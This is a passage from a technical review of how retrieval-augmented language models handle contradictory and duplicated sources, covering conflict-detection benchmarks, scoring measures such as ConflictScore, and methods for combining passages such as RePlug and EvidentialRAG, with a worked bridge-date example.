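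The effect of order varied. Qwen2.5-32B favoured the second and third statements, while Llama-3.3-70B favoured the first. Several models favoured the last statement much more when it was near the end of the text. The detailed results show no general bias towards recent statements, although the abstract mentions one. The sound or spelling of a name also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B strongly disfavoured "Zequarith", although nothing in the text made it less credible.

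Averaged over the ten models, 82.6 percent of written answers gave one name, 14.2 percent mentioned more than one, and 3.1 percent declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. The share giving a single name ranged from 65 percent for Qwen2.5-32B to 98 percent for Gemma-2-9B. Kurfalı calls giving a single name "conflict blindness", which is close to conflict suppression as defined earlier. The averages leave out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two stronger models of the time. In a trial with 50 texts, both consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to choose. The researchers did not test them further, partly because of the cost.

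A retest with newer models shows how much the instructions matter. For *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) hid two incompatible names in collections of news articles and tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2. One article might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, and another John Ashwren. The prompt told the model to answer with only the full name. When the collections were about 1,000 words long, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 2 of 3,000 answers. Without that instruction, it gave both in 1,113, or 37 percent.

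Asking for a short answer may therefore lead the model to hide conflicts. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 left out one of the names 63 percent of the time in a text only a few pages long. The researchers set the models to their lowest level of reasoning and warn that the findings may not hold at the highest. They also cite earlier work in which leading models found about 60 percent of planted contradictions when told to look for them.

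The same experiment is relevant to branches that search in different languages. Language decided the choice in fewer than one case in ten, but when it did, most models tended not to choose the name that appeared in Russian. Many also favoured the name that appeared in the language of the question.

### Copied sources from several branches

Parallel searches make repetition more likely, because each rewording of a query can find a different copy of the same report. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) studied a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, and their software linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles.

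GroupQA removed source names and dates, so it can't show whether a reliable source would outweigh the copies. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, added fictional sources to tables of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. They tested 13 open models, which generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government table against the same claim from social media in three ways:

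| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

Both versions with two tables reversed the preference for the government source. The single table did not, even though it named as many supporters as the first version, so the models were responding mostly to repeated text. Telling them to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent.

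In the bridge example, the model may therefore still answer 1931, which three pages repeat, even if the prompt labels D as an archive record. These models had to choose between fixed options without reasoning first, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a system that writes full answers.

Another approach is to tell the model which reports are copies. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, each supported by one or three reports, and asked whether the claims were true. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. No report in these prompts contradicted the claim.

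| Model | Accepted after one report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had no significant effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less affected by identical copies but accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, which is how copied material often reaches a pooled prompt. With the note, it rejected every claim, including true ones and ones it would have accepted from a single unlabelled report, so it was treating the note as a warning rather than just counting the three reports as one.

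Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a problem with an exact solution. A hidden fact is either 0 or 1. Two sources each produce three reports about it, and each report is right 65 percent of the time. The prompt states how strongly the errors of reports from the same source are linked, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability for every case. When three reports from one source agree, their proper weight depends on that link:

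| Correlation between reports from one source | Weight of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 |

The researchers then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports' errors were independent, this threw away useful evidence. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. Following the rule produces an error of almost exactly that size, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error when reports were independent and reduced it when they were copies.

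Some current models can therefore weigh related reports very accurately when the prompt explains how they are related. Retrieved web pages rarely come with that explanation, so a RAG system would have to work out the relationships itself. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. Another test measures what share of the names, dates and figures in a later report are missing from an earlier one, and counts the later report as a copy if that share is below 40 percent. It caught 91 percent of the rewordings by one model, but only 17 percent of real articles that journalists had adapted from a shared source.

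That second test, like a ranking penalty for similar passages, could reject the archive record (D) as redundant. Suppose D mentions five names and dates, and A contains all of them except 1934. Only 20 percent of D's details are new, so the software would classify D as a copy of A, the page it contradicts.

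## Whether written answers report the disagreement: three benchmarks

A model that favours 1931 can still tell the reader about 1934, or it can recognise the conflict and leave it out. On GroupQA, models usually detected conflicts when Naphade asked about them, but they might not have mentioned the conflicts unprompted. To find out what readers learn, researchers have to score the written answers, which CONFLICTS, NATCONFQA and ConflictScore do in different ways.

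### How a one-sided answer gets full marks

Suppose a test gives 1931 as the correct answer to the bridge question. A system that replies "1931" and cites page A gets full marks on both exact match and a citation check. Exact match only compares the reply with the reference answer, and the citation check only tests whether page A supports the reply, so neither involves the archive record, D. Exact match would even reject a better reply, "Three pages give 1931, but an archive record gives 1934", because its wording differs from the reference.

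Many researchers use a looser rule and accept any reply that contains the reference answer. The two-sided reply now passes, but so does the one-sided reply, and so can a reply that invents a way to reconcile the sources. The *Prison Break* reply described earlier would pass because it contained the correct date.

Checking a reply claim by claim can still miss disagreement if the check pools the documents. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConflictScore* that FActScore, an earlier measure of factual accuracy, counts a claim as supported if any document supports it. In their example, a reply makes six claims, each supported by at least one document, but other documents contradict four of them. FActScore would still give the reply a perfect 1.0.

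### CONFLICTS: whether the reply suits the conflict

Cattan and colleagues scored replies to the 458 CONFLICTS questions in three ways. Factual grounding is the share of factual sentences that the search results support. Answer recall is the share of replies that contain the correct answer. It covers only the 228 questions with a single correct answer, so it leaves out every question on which experts or studies disagree. Expected behaviour is the share of replies that handle the sources as their type of conflict requires. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored this using separate instructions and examples for each type, and its judgements matched human ones on 89 percent of a sample of 100.

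The researchers tested five models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. With an ordinary prompt, answer recall was 87 to 92 percent and factual grounding was 90 to 99 percent, but only 59 to 68 percent of the replies showed the expected behaviour.

Expected behaviour rose by 9 points on average when the models first classified the conflict and then wrote their replies with that classification in the prompt. When they classified and replied in one step, it rose by 6.8 points according to the paper's results table, although the text gives 5.5. When the researchers supplied the experts' classification instead, it rose by 24 points. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from misclassification, since even the best model identified the type of conflict only 65 percent of the time.

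For Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, the effect depended heavily on the type of conflict:

| Type | Ordinary prompt | One step | Two steps | Experts' classification supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2% | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 78.8% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
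| No conflict | 78.4% | 71.0% | 74.7% | 90.1% |

Nearly all of the two-step version's improvement came from the first row. The percentages correspond to about 43 more suitable replies about conflicting opinions, one more about outdated or false information, and six fewer where there was no conflict. Losing six suitable replies could be chance, but the one-step version lost about twelve, so prompting a model to look for conflicts may make it report some that don't exist.

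Cattan and colleagues also read 40 replies in which this model had failed. When sources held conflicting opinions, it presented only one view or strongly favoured one. For example, one reply to a question about where the style of hot dog originated described only the Chicago version and left out the competing claims of Frankfurt and Vienna. When the sources agreed or one was out of date, the model usually failed by hedging unnecessarily. One reply about visitors to the International Space Station gave 258 people, then said other sources put the number above 260, as if the sources disagreed. A suitable reply gave the latest total, 279, and labelled the lower numbers as older.

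### Counting the answers and the conflicts between them

A reply can include both answers without saying that they conflict. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (*Consensus or Conflict?*, 2025) address this with NATCONFQA, a set of 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without. They started from fact-checking collections on climate and health, in which some evidence supports a claim and other evidence refutes it. Annotators turned the claims into questions and marked which pairs of answers conflict. Each question has an average of 5.6 passages of about 252 words.

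The scoring treats answers and conflicts separately. Answer recall is the share of reference answers that appear in the reply, and conflict recall is the share of conflicting pairs that the reply presents as conflicting. Conflict precision is the share of the reply's reported conflicts that exist in the passages. The bridge question has two answers and one conflicting pair:

| Reply | Answer recall | Conflict recall |
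|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| "It opened to traffic in 1931 and was inaugurated in 1934." | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| "Three pages give 1931, but an archive record gives 1934." | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The second reply gets full marks for answer recall, although nothing in the passages supports its explanation. It gets no credit for reporting the conflict.

Nachshoni and colleagues tested eight leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The models usually gave answers that were in the passages, but they left out others and had difficulty telling which pairs of answers conflicted. When they failed, they tended to choose one answer, try to reconcile incompatible answers, or decline to answer.

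### ConflictScore: how much of a report is in dispute

ConflictScore is a measure for longer texts, in which one paragraph may report a dispute and the next may ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate it in three steps. A language model splits the text into individual claims. A model then compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Finally, a program combines the labels into two scores:

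- ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) is the share of claims that have at least one supporting and at least one contradicting document.
- ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) takes, for each claim, the number of contradicting documents divided by the number of supporting and contradicting documents together, then averages the result over all claims.

Lower is better for both. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so a claim that mentions both sides can have support from documents on both sides.

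The reply "The bridge opened in 1931" contains one claim, which A, B and C support and D contradicts. Its CS-C is 1 and its CS-R is 1/4. "The bridge opened in 1934" also has a CS-C of 1, but its CS-R is 3/4. If the reply is "Three pages give 1931, but an archive record gives 1934", and the model treats it as one claim, both scores are 0 because all four documents support at least part of it.

However, the model might split that last reply into "Three pages give 1931" and "An archive record gives 1934". If it labels the documents by the year they give, each statement has documents for and against it. CS-C is then 1, and CS-R is the average of 0.25 and 0.75, or 0.5. The most informative reply would score worse than the one that omits 1934.

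The copied pages also distort the result. If the system had retrieved only A and D, "The bridge opened in 1931" would have a CS-R of 0.5, so adding two copies of A makes the conflict look half as severe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives every document equal weight, whatever its reliability, and suggest adding weights for trustworthiness. These weights would also need to account for copying.

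To test the labelling step, the researchers assembled 2,293 claims with documents from earlier datasets. The evidence conflicted for 1,280 of the claims. For 93 percent of the claims, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether there was a conflict. It was less reliable on claims about controversial questions, where it reported a conflict for 13 of the 79 that had none. The researchers checked 50 of its apparent errors by hand and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the data.

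They then gave three models the documents for 100 controversial questions and asked each to write a three-paragraph report on the question's main subject, such as infinite scrolling in web design. The ordinary prompt contained nothing about disagreement. In the balanced prompt, they told the model to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts. A longer version added detailed rules, such as attributing statements to their sources and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agreed.

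| Model | CS-C, ordinary prompt | CS-C, balanced prompt | CS-C, detailed rules | CS-R, ordinary prompt | CS-R, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.146 | 0.142 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.152 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 | 0.171 | 0.164 |

With every prompt, at least half the claims had documents on both sides. The balanced prompt reduced that share by less than two percentage points in each model, and Qwen3-32B scored worse with the detailed rules than with no instruction. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error and describe the results as suggestive.

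Prompting had only a small effect here, but in CONFLICTS it doubled the share of suitable replies about conflicting opinions. The two benchmarks use different prompts and tasks, and CONFLICTS scores each reply as a whole, while ConflictScore scores each claim separately. Instructions to attribute every statement may produce sentences such as "one article reports X" and "another reports Y", which together make a balanced report but can each count as a disputed claim. Liu and colleagues suggest this may explain why the detailed rules did poorly. The table is therefore weak evidence that prompts for balance don't work.

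The labels can also help a model revise its answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Four models answered using ten search results, received details of any conflicting evidence and then answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Simply telling the models in advance to watch for contradictions raised it by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

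Some revisions made the answers worse. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It then switched to the wrong answer, citing several documents that said chewing was illegal. The experiment measured which option the models chose, so it doesn't show whether the feedback would make a written answer report a conflict more clearly.

ConflictScore can detect only conflicts within the documents the evaluator supplies. If rank fusion had removed D and the evaluator supplied only the three passages left in the prompt, "The bridge opened in 1931" would get a perfect 0 on both scores. Scoring the same reply against everything the branches retrieved would reveal the conflict.

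### A stricter yes-or-no test

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that gives no credit for a partly balanced answer. An answer scores 1 if it explicitly says that the sources conflict and describes how. It scores 0 if it ignores the conflict, adopts one side without mentioning the other, invents an explanation that reconciles the sources, or says only that there is not enough information.

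The benchmark comes from the logs of business RAG systems in China and includes 309 cases with factual conflicts. Only 27 of these occurred naturally. For the other 282, a language model wrote passages that contradicted the retrieved ones. The cases also come with many other instructions, on things like format, tone and citations. The underlying set averages about eight of these per question.

The best of 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, recognised 44.3 percent of the conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 42.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 26.9 percent and GPT-4.1 18.5 percent. These models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Extended reasoning seemed to help, as DeepSeek-V3.1, a related model without it, recognised 29.8 percent.

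Using artificial conflicts may not have made the test much harder or easier. Average recognition was 36.0 percent for natural conflicts and 32.2 percent for artificial ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison is imprecise because there were only 27 natural cases. The scoring appears sound, since the language model's judgments of whether an answer had reported a conflict closely matched those of human experts.

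Some cases included explicit instructions for handling evidence, for example to present and cite both sides of a contradiction. All 13 models recognised significantly more conflicts in these cases than in the others. Miao and colleagues did not assign the instructions at random, so the two groups of cases may differ in other ways. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.2 almost never gave both names when the prompt asked for only one.

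EnterpriseRAG's strict rule can penalise a good answer. In one of the benchmark's examples, an internal memo schedules a company's financial conference for 28 October, but a notice on the company's website reschedules it for 29 October. Under the CONFLICTS guidelines, this is a case of outdated information, and an answer that gave only the new date would be suitable. On EnterpriseRAG, the same answer would score 0 for leaving out the memo. Low scores therefore reflect some harmless omissions as well as harmful ones.

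### False balance

A system can also make the opposite mistake by presenting a settled matter as disputed. *False balance* usually means treating an established scientific finding and fringe claims against it as similarly credible. The space-station reply contained a milder version of this error, presenting an old total as if it conflicted with a newer one.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models move towards false balance when users express doubt about climate science, and found that they did not. Sceptical documents may have a different effect, because a RAG system may be told to rely on the documents it retrieves. A search for opposing views can also retrieve a fringe page on almost any subject.

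A benchmark can detect false balance only if it includes questions without a real dispute and penalizes replies that invent one. EnterpriseRAG measures conflict recognition only on cases that contain a conflict, so a system that treated every question as disputed would lose no points on that measure. Answer recall would not reveal the mistake either, because it measures only what a reply leaves out.

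ConflictScore is also unsuitable. If every document said the bridge opened in 1931, "The bridge may have opened in 1931" would get the same perfect score as "The bridge opened in 1931." If nine reliable documents supported a claim and one conspiracy site contradicted it, the claim would count as disputed, so a model could improve its score by including the site's view in the report.

CONFLICTS can detect false balance because 161 of its questions call for a direct answer with no expression of doubt. NATCONFQA can detect it through conflict precision, which falls when a reply reports a conflict that the passages don't contain. Its annotators had to write the questions by hand partly because even the best models often reported conflicts where there were none. However, NATCONFQA's labels record whether the passages disagree, and passages can disagree about something scientists regard as settled.

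*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) extends the CONFLICTS approach to 736 new questions, including 211 with no conflict. One of its scores covers the 487 questions that have a single correct conclusion. A reply passes only if it states the correct answer as its conclusion, rather than just attributing that answer to a source. "Some sources say that the season premiered in April, while others say May" would fail, although it contains the right month and would pass a check for the reference answer.

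Mishra and colleagues also trained four open models to judge each document and identify the type of conflict before answering or declining to answer. The models improved most clearly at declining when the documents could not support an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary refusals, the untrained models scored at most 0.429 and the trained ones at least 0.826. With a short prompt, models trained on the same questions without the intermediate judgements did worse on every measure, including whether the reply suited the type of conflict.

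Tests of false balance in the stricter sense, where a fringe source contradicts an established finding, are still small. CONFLICTS has five questions involving misinformation, and the set by Mishra and colleagues has 37. These benchmarks mostly measure unnecessary hedging about ordinary facts, such as release dates and totals, so a good score is weak evidence of how a system would handle a page that denies climate change.

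## Averaging word probabilities across passages: RePlug

RePlug runs the language model separately on each passage and averages the next-word probabilities. With a pooled prompt, the model instead reads all the passages together and merges them itself. Comparing the probabilities from each run could show how much the passages disagree, but RePlug keeps only the average.

### How RePlug combines passages

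A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. After "The bridge opened in", it might give 1931 a probability of 0.6 and 1934 a probability of 0.1, and divide the rest among other continuations.

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, wanted to add retrieval to large models that developers could use only through a provider's interface. They also wanted to use more passages than fitted into the prompts of the time. RePlug puts each retrieved passage in front of a separate copy of the question and runs the same model on every copy. It then calculates a weighted average for every possible next word:

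P(next word) = sum over passages of weight(*d*) × P(next word given passage *d*, the question and the words so far)

weight(*d*) = e^*s*(*d*) / sum of e^*s* over all retrieved passages

Here *s* is the search score, the cosine similarity between the passage's vector and the question's. The weights add up to 1. They tend to be fairly even because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. For example, two passages with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 get weights of 55 and 45 percent. Every run continues from the word the system chose, so the system writes a single answer.

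Shi and colleagues tested RePlug with Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, Codex answered 40.6 percent of the questions correctly alone and 44.7 percent with RePlug. An earlier study had reported 44.2 percent for Codex with ten passages in one prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Codex scored 73.6 percent alone, 76.0 percent with the passages in one prompt, and 76.8 percent with RePlug. Most of the gain therefore came from retrieval, and little from the method of merging. Averaging over random documents made the model's predictions worse, so averaging doesn't help by itself. None of these tests measured how RePlug handles conflicting passages.

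Other researchers have reused the idea. *RA-DIT* (2023) adopted the same weighted mixture, and RobustRAG sums word probabilities to defend against planted passages. An ensemble of RAG systems has also included RePlug.

### Whole answers or single words

The formula goes back to the two versions of the original RAG system, which Lewis and colleagues called RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token:

RAG-Sequence: P(answer) = sum over passages of [weight × product over words of P(word given the passage and earlier words)]

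RAG-Token: P(answer) = product over words of [sum over passages of weight × P(word given the passage and earlier words)]

RAG-Sequence averages the probabilities of whole answers across passages, while RAG-Token averages the probabilities of each token. Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* that RePlug uses the RAG-Token formula. If the answer is a single token, the two formulas give the same result.

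RAG-Token and RAG-Sequence weight the passages differently after the first word of an answer. RAG-Token keeps each passage's weight fixed throughout. RAG-Sequence is mathematically equivalent to updating the weights after every word, so that a passage gains influence if it made the words already written likely.

The full dates in the earlier example show the effect. Passage A gives 4 May 1931, and passage D gives 12 June 1934. Suppose the passages start with equal weights, and for both the day and the year, the model is 90 percent likely to copy its passage and 10 percent likely to write the other passage's value. Once the answer begins "4 May", RAG-Sequence raises A's weight to 0.9 and lowers D's to 0.1. The probability of 1934 is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. RAG-Token leaves both weights at 0.5, so the probability is 0.5. Half of its answers that begin "4 May" would give 4 May 1934,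 a date in neither passage.

A real model might do better, because the run given D is also given "4 May" and could detect that the words don't match D. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often RePlug produces mixed answers. *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives "Albert Newton" as an example of a related error in models that write several words at once.

RAG-Sequence takes more work to run because it has to search for likely answers with each passage separately, then calculate the probability of every candidate under every passage. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, it was only slightly better at short answers, getting 44.5 percent correct on Natural Questions against 44.1 for RAG-Token, and 56.8 percent on TriviaQA against 55.2. RAG-Token was better at writing quiz clues, which often combine two facts. Mixing passages word by word can therefore help when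 they complement each other, but the formula works the same way when they conflict.

Combining probabilities word by word can also produce vague answers. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". To find completions that suited both, they multiplied the probabilities instead of averaging them. Multiplying word by word gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions corrected this. In the bridge example, multiplying word by word might produce "in the early 1930s", which avoids the conflict without reporting it.

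### Disagreement and doubt can have the same average

Suppose the bridge question has only two possible answers, 1931 and 1934, each one token long, and all four passages have equal weight. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the year in its passage, the average for 1931 is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4, or 0.7. The average would also be 0.7 if all four passages were vague and the model assigned 1931 a probability of 0.7 after reading each one.

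A system that picks the most probable word prints "1931" in both cases. The answer should give both years when the passages contradict each other, and say that 1931 is likely but uncertain when they are all vague.

Entropy can tell the cases apart. It measures how uncertain a probability distribution is:

entropy = −(sum over answers of *p* × log₂ *p*)

With two possible answers, entropy is 0 bits when one is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely. A distribution of 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and one of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.47 bits. The disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the separate runs:

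| Case | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the runs | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passages support 1931, one supports 1934 | 0.88 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.41 bits |
| All four passages weakly support 1931 | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) uses this difference, known as mutual information, to measure disagreement among several models. The same calculation applies to the bridge example, where one model reads several passages. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) lists uses for the disagreement component, such as deciding when to withhold a prediction. RePlug already has every probability the calculation needs, so it could flag the conflict with almost no extra computation.

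One weakness of the measure is that copied pages reduce it. With only A and D, the disagreement is 0.53 bits, and adding B and C lowers it to 0.41. With ten pages for 1931 and one for 1934, it would be 0.19. A system that reported conflicts only when the measure exceeded a fixed threshold could therefore miss a conflict because many sites had copied the same year.

Merging whole pipelines can reduce the measured disagreement further. In the three-branch version of the example, D shares a prompt with A and C. Suppose that branches 1 and 2 give 1931 a probability of 0.9, and branch 3, whose prompt contains both years, gives it 0.6. The disagreement is 0.09 bits, because most of the conflict appears as uncertainty within branch 3.

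Differences in wording can also look like disagreement. One run may give the highest probability to "1931" as the first word and another to "It", even if both would go on to give the same year. Pham Van and Tran (2026) experimented with a different decoding method in *Don't Pick a Winner*. They could treat the first token as the start of the answer in only 52 to 59 percent of cases, although the prompt ended with "Answer:".

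Pham Van and Tran's study also shows why a system shouldn't use the amount of disagreement to decide which side to trust. For two equally weighted sources, the entropy difference equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They calculated it between Llama-3.1-8B's predictions with and without retrieved facts, so the conflict was between the context and the model's memory. When the retrieved facts were wrong, the average divergence was 0.375 if the model knew the right answer and 0.367 if it didn't. The divergence was higher for wrong facts than for right ones, but it couldn't be used to tell whether the model's memory was reliable.

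AdaCAD gives the context more influence as the divergence grows. On 267 questions that the model could answer from memory but for which the context was wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.9 percent for an ordinary prompt. When the context was right, AdaCAD had the best score of any method tested.

### Other ways to combine the probabilities

Search scores are a poor guide to which passage contains the answer. Qiu and colleagues mixed one passage that answered a question with similar passages that didn't. The search model rated the useful passage as closer to the question only about 57 percent of the time. They proposed giving more weight, at each word, to passages that leave the language model less uncertain, as measured by entropy. The table shows the average change in exactly correct answers compared with a pooled prompt, across four question sets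 and with 5, 10 or 20 passages.

| Weights | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −9.4 points | −8.9 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| Search scores (RePlug) | −1.6 | −1.3 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Low entropy | +2.5 | +1.7 | +4.3 | +1.0 |

RePlug did worse than the pooled prompt with three of the four models, so its small advantage with Codex did not carry over. The four are small models from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may behave differently. Giving more weight to passages that produce low-entropy predictions helps when some passages are irrelevant, because an irrelevant passage usually produces a high-entropy prediction. In the bridge example, all four passages produce predictions with equal entropy, so they keep the same weight.

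Multiplying the probabilities exposes the conflict no better than averaging them. With equal weights, Chan and colleagues' product rule raises the probability of 1931 from 0.70 to 0.75. They found that rules of this kind, which favour answers that are plausible under every member of the ensemble, consistently beat averaging. However, they combined different prompts and models, and did not test contradictory documents.

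Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, replaced the average with a maximum. Their system adjusts the word scores from each passage for the passage's relevance and for what the model would have written without it. It then picks the word with the highest score from any single passage and adds that word to every run. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B found the answer 85 percent of the time with the best version of the method and 79 percent of the time with a pooled prompt.

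Taking the maximum helps with the bridge question in one way, because three copies of a claim count no more than one. If the model is equally sure of both years and has no preference from memory, the system picks the year from the more relevant passage. But it still prints only one year, and it can switch passages between words. Corallo and Papotti designed it to switch for questions where one document identifies a person or place and another contains the answer. When documents conflict, this switching could combine the day from A with the year from D.

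### EvidentialRAG: keeping the conflict as a number

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) measures the conflict between passages before the system writes an answer, and uses the result to decide what kind of answer to give. The method works with claims instead of word probabilities, so it doesn't need access to the model's internal scores. A small model, Llama-3-8B, reads each passage, extracts the answer it supports and scores the evidence for each candidate answer. Different wordings of the same answer count as one claim.

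The system converts the scores into shares using a Dirichlet distribution, which describes both how likely each answer is and how much evidence there is. With *M* candidate answers, it adds 1 to the evidence for each and calls the total *S*:

belief in an answer = evidence for that answer / *S*

uncommitted share = *M* / *S*

Suppose a passage about the bridge has an evidence score of 8 for the year it states and 0 for the other year. *S* is then 9 + 1 = 10, so 0.8 goes to the stated year and 0.2 stays uncommitted. An irrelevant passage scores 0 for both years, so everything stays uncommitted.

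To combine two passages, the system multiplies each of the first passage's shares by each of the second's. The product counts towards a year if both shares support that year, or if one supports it and the other is uncommitted. If both shares are uncommitted, the product is too. If they support different years, the product counts towards the conflict, *K*.

Combining A, B and C gives 0.992 for 1931 and leaves 0.008 uncommitted. When D is added, *K* is 0.992 × 0.8, or 0.79. Dempster's rule, the traditional way to combine such evidence, deletes *K* and scales up what is left. It would put 1931 at 0.96, with almost no trace of the conflict. EvidentialRAG instead moves 60 percent of *K* into the uncommitted share and divides the other 40 percent between the years in proportion to their non-conflicting support. The final shares are 0.51 for 1931, 0.02 for 1934 and 0.48 uncommitted.

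The system's response depends on the uncommitted share. Below 0.35, it answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it prompts the language model to explain that the sources disagree and summarise the competing claims, so at 0.48 the reader would learn about both years. At 0.65 or above, it abstains.

That result depends on D coming last. The system combines passages one at a time, and each later page that gives 1931 turns most of the uncommitted share into support for 1931:

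| Order of passages | Uncommitted share | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.48 | Reports the conflict |
| A, B, D, C | 0.13 | 1931 |
| D, A, B, C | 0.08 | 1931 |

With these evidence scores, one copy after D is enough to hide the conflict. Hossain and colleagues tested different settings for the rule but not different passage orders. The system also records the average conflict between pairs of passages, which is 0.32 here in any order, but doesn't use it to choose the type of answer. *ERA* (2026) uses Dempster's rule to calculate a similar conflict score between model memory and retrieved text.

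The main test used questions with unreliable or contradictory retrieved evidence, taken from CRAG, a benchmark for RAG systems. All systems searched the same collection and wrote their answers with Llama-3-70B. In Self-RAG, the model critiques the passages and its own answer. Corrective RAG checks the search results and takes corrective steps if they look poor.

| System | "Conflict resolution" | Unsupported answers | Abstentions |
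|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 12.1% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| Self-RAG | 28.4% | 52.1% | 18.4% |
| Corrective RAG | 35.2% | 45.3% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 51.2% | 34.8% | 39.2% |

Hossain and colleagues use "conflict resolution" to mean an answer that acknowledges the disagreement, summarises the competing claims and avoids overconfidence. This is closer to reporting a conflict than to resolving it in the sense defined earlier. An answer is unsupported if it contains at least one factual statement that the evidence or the reference answer contradicts or does not support.

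A language model scored the answers, and people checked 200 of them, drawn from all the systems and datasets. The check suggested that the model's scores were slightly too favorable, so the researchers lowered EvidentialRAG's conflict score from 52.5 to 51.2 percent and raised its rate of unsupported answers from 33.1 to 34.8 percent. They adjusted only these two figures, both to EvidentialRAG's disadvantage, so the comparison mixes corrected and uncorrected scores. The corrections are small next to EvidentialRAG's 16-point lead over Corrective RAG in conflict resolution.

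The calculation accounts for only part of the improvement. Without the rule that preserves conflict, the conflict score fell to 36.5 percent. Without the step that chooses between answering, explaining and abstaining, it fell to 29.8 percent. That step explicitly tells the model to describe the disagreement, and none of the three comparison systems has an equivalent. The experiment didn't test a plain RAG system with the same instruction, so it doesn't show how much the calculation adds. The CONFLICTS results suggest that prompting alone can make a large difference.

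## Counting votes to resist planted passages: RobustRAG

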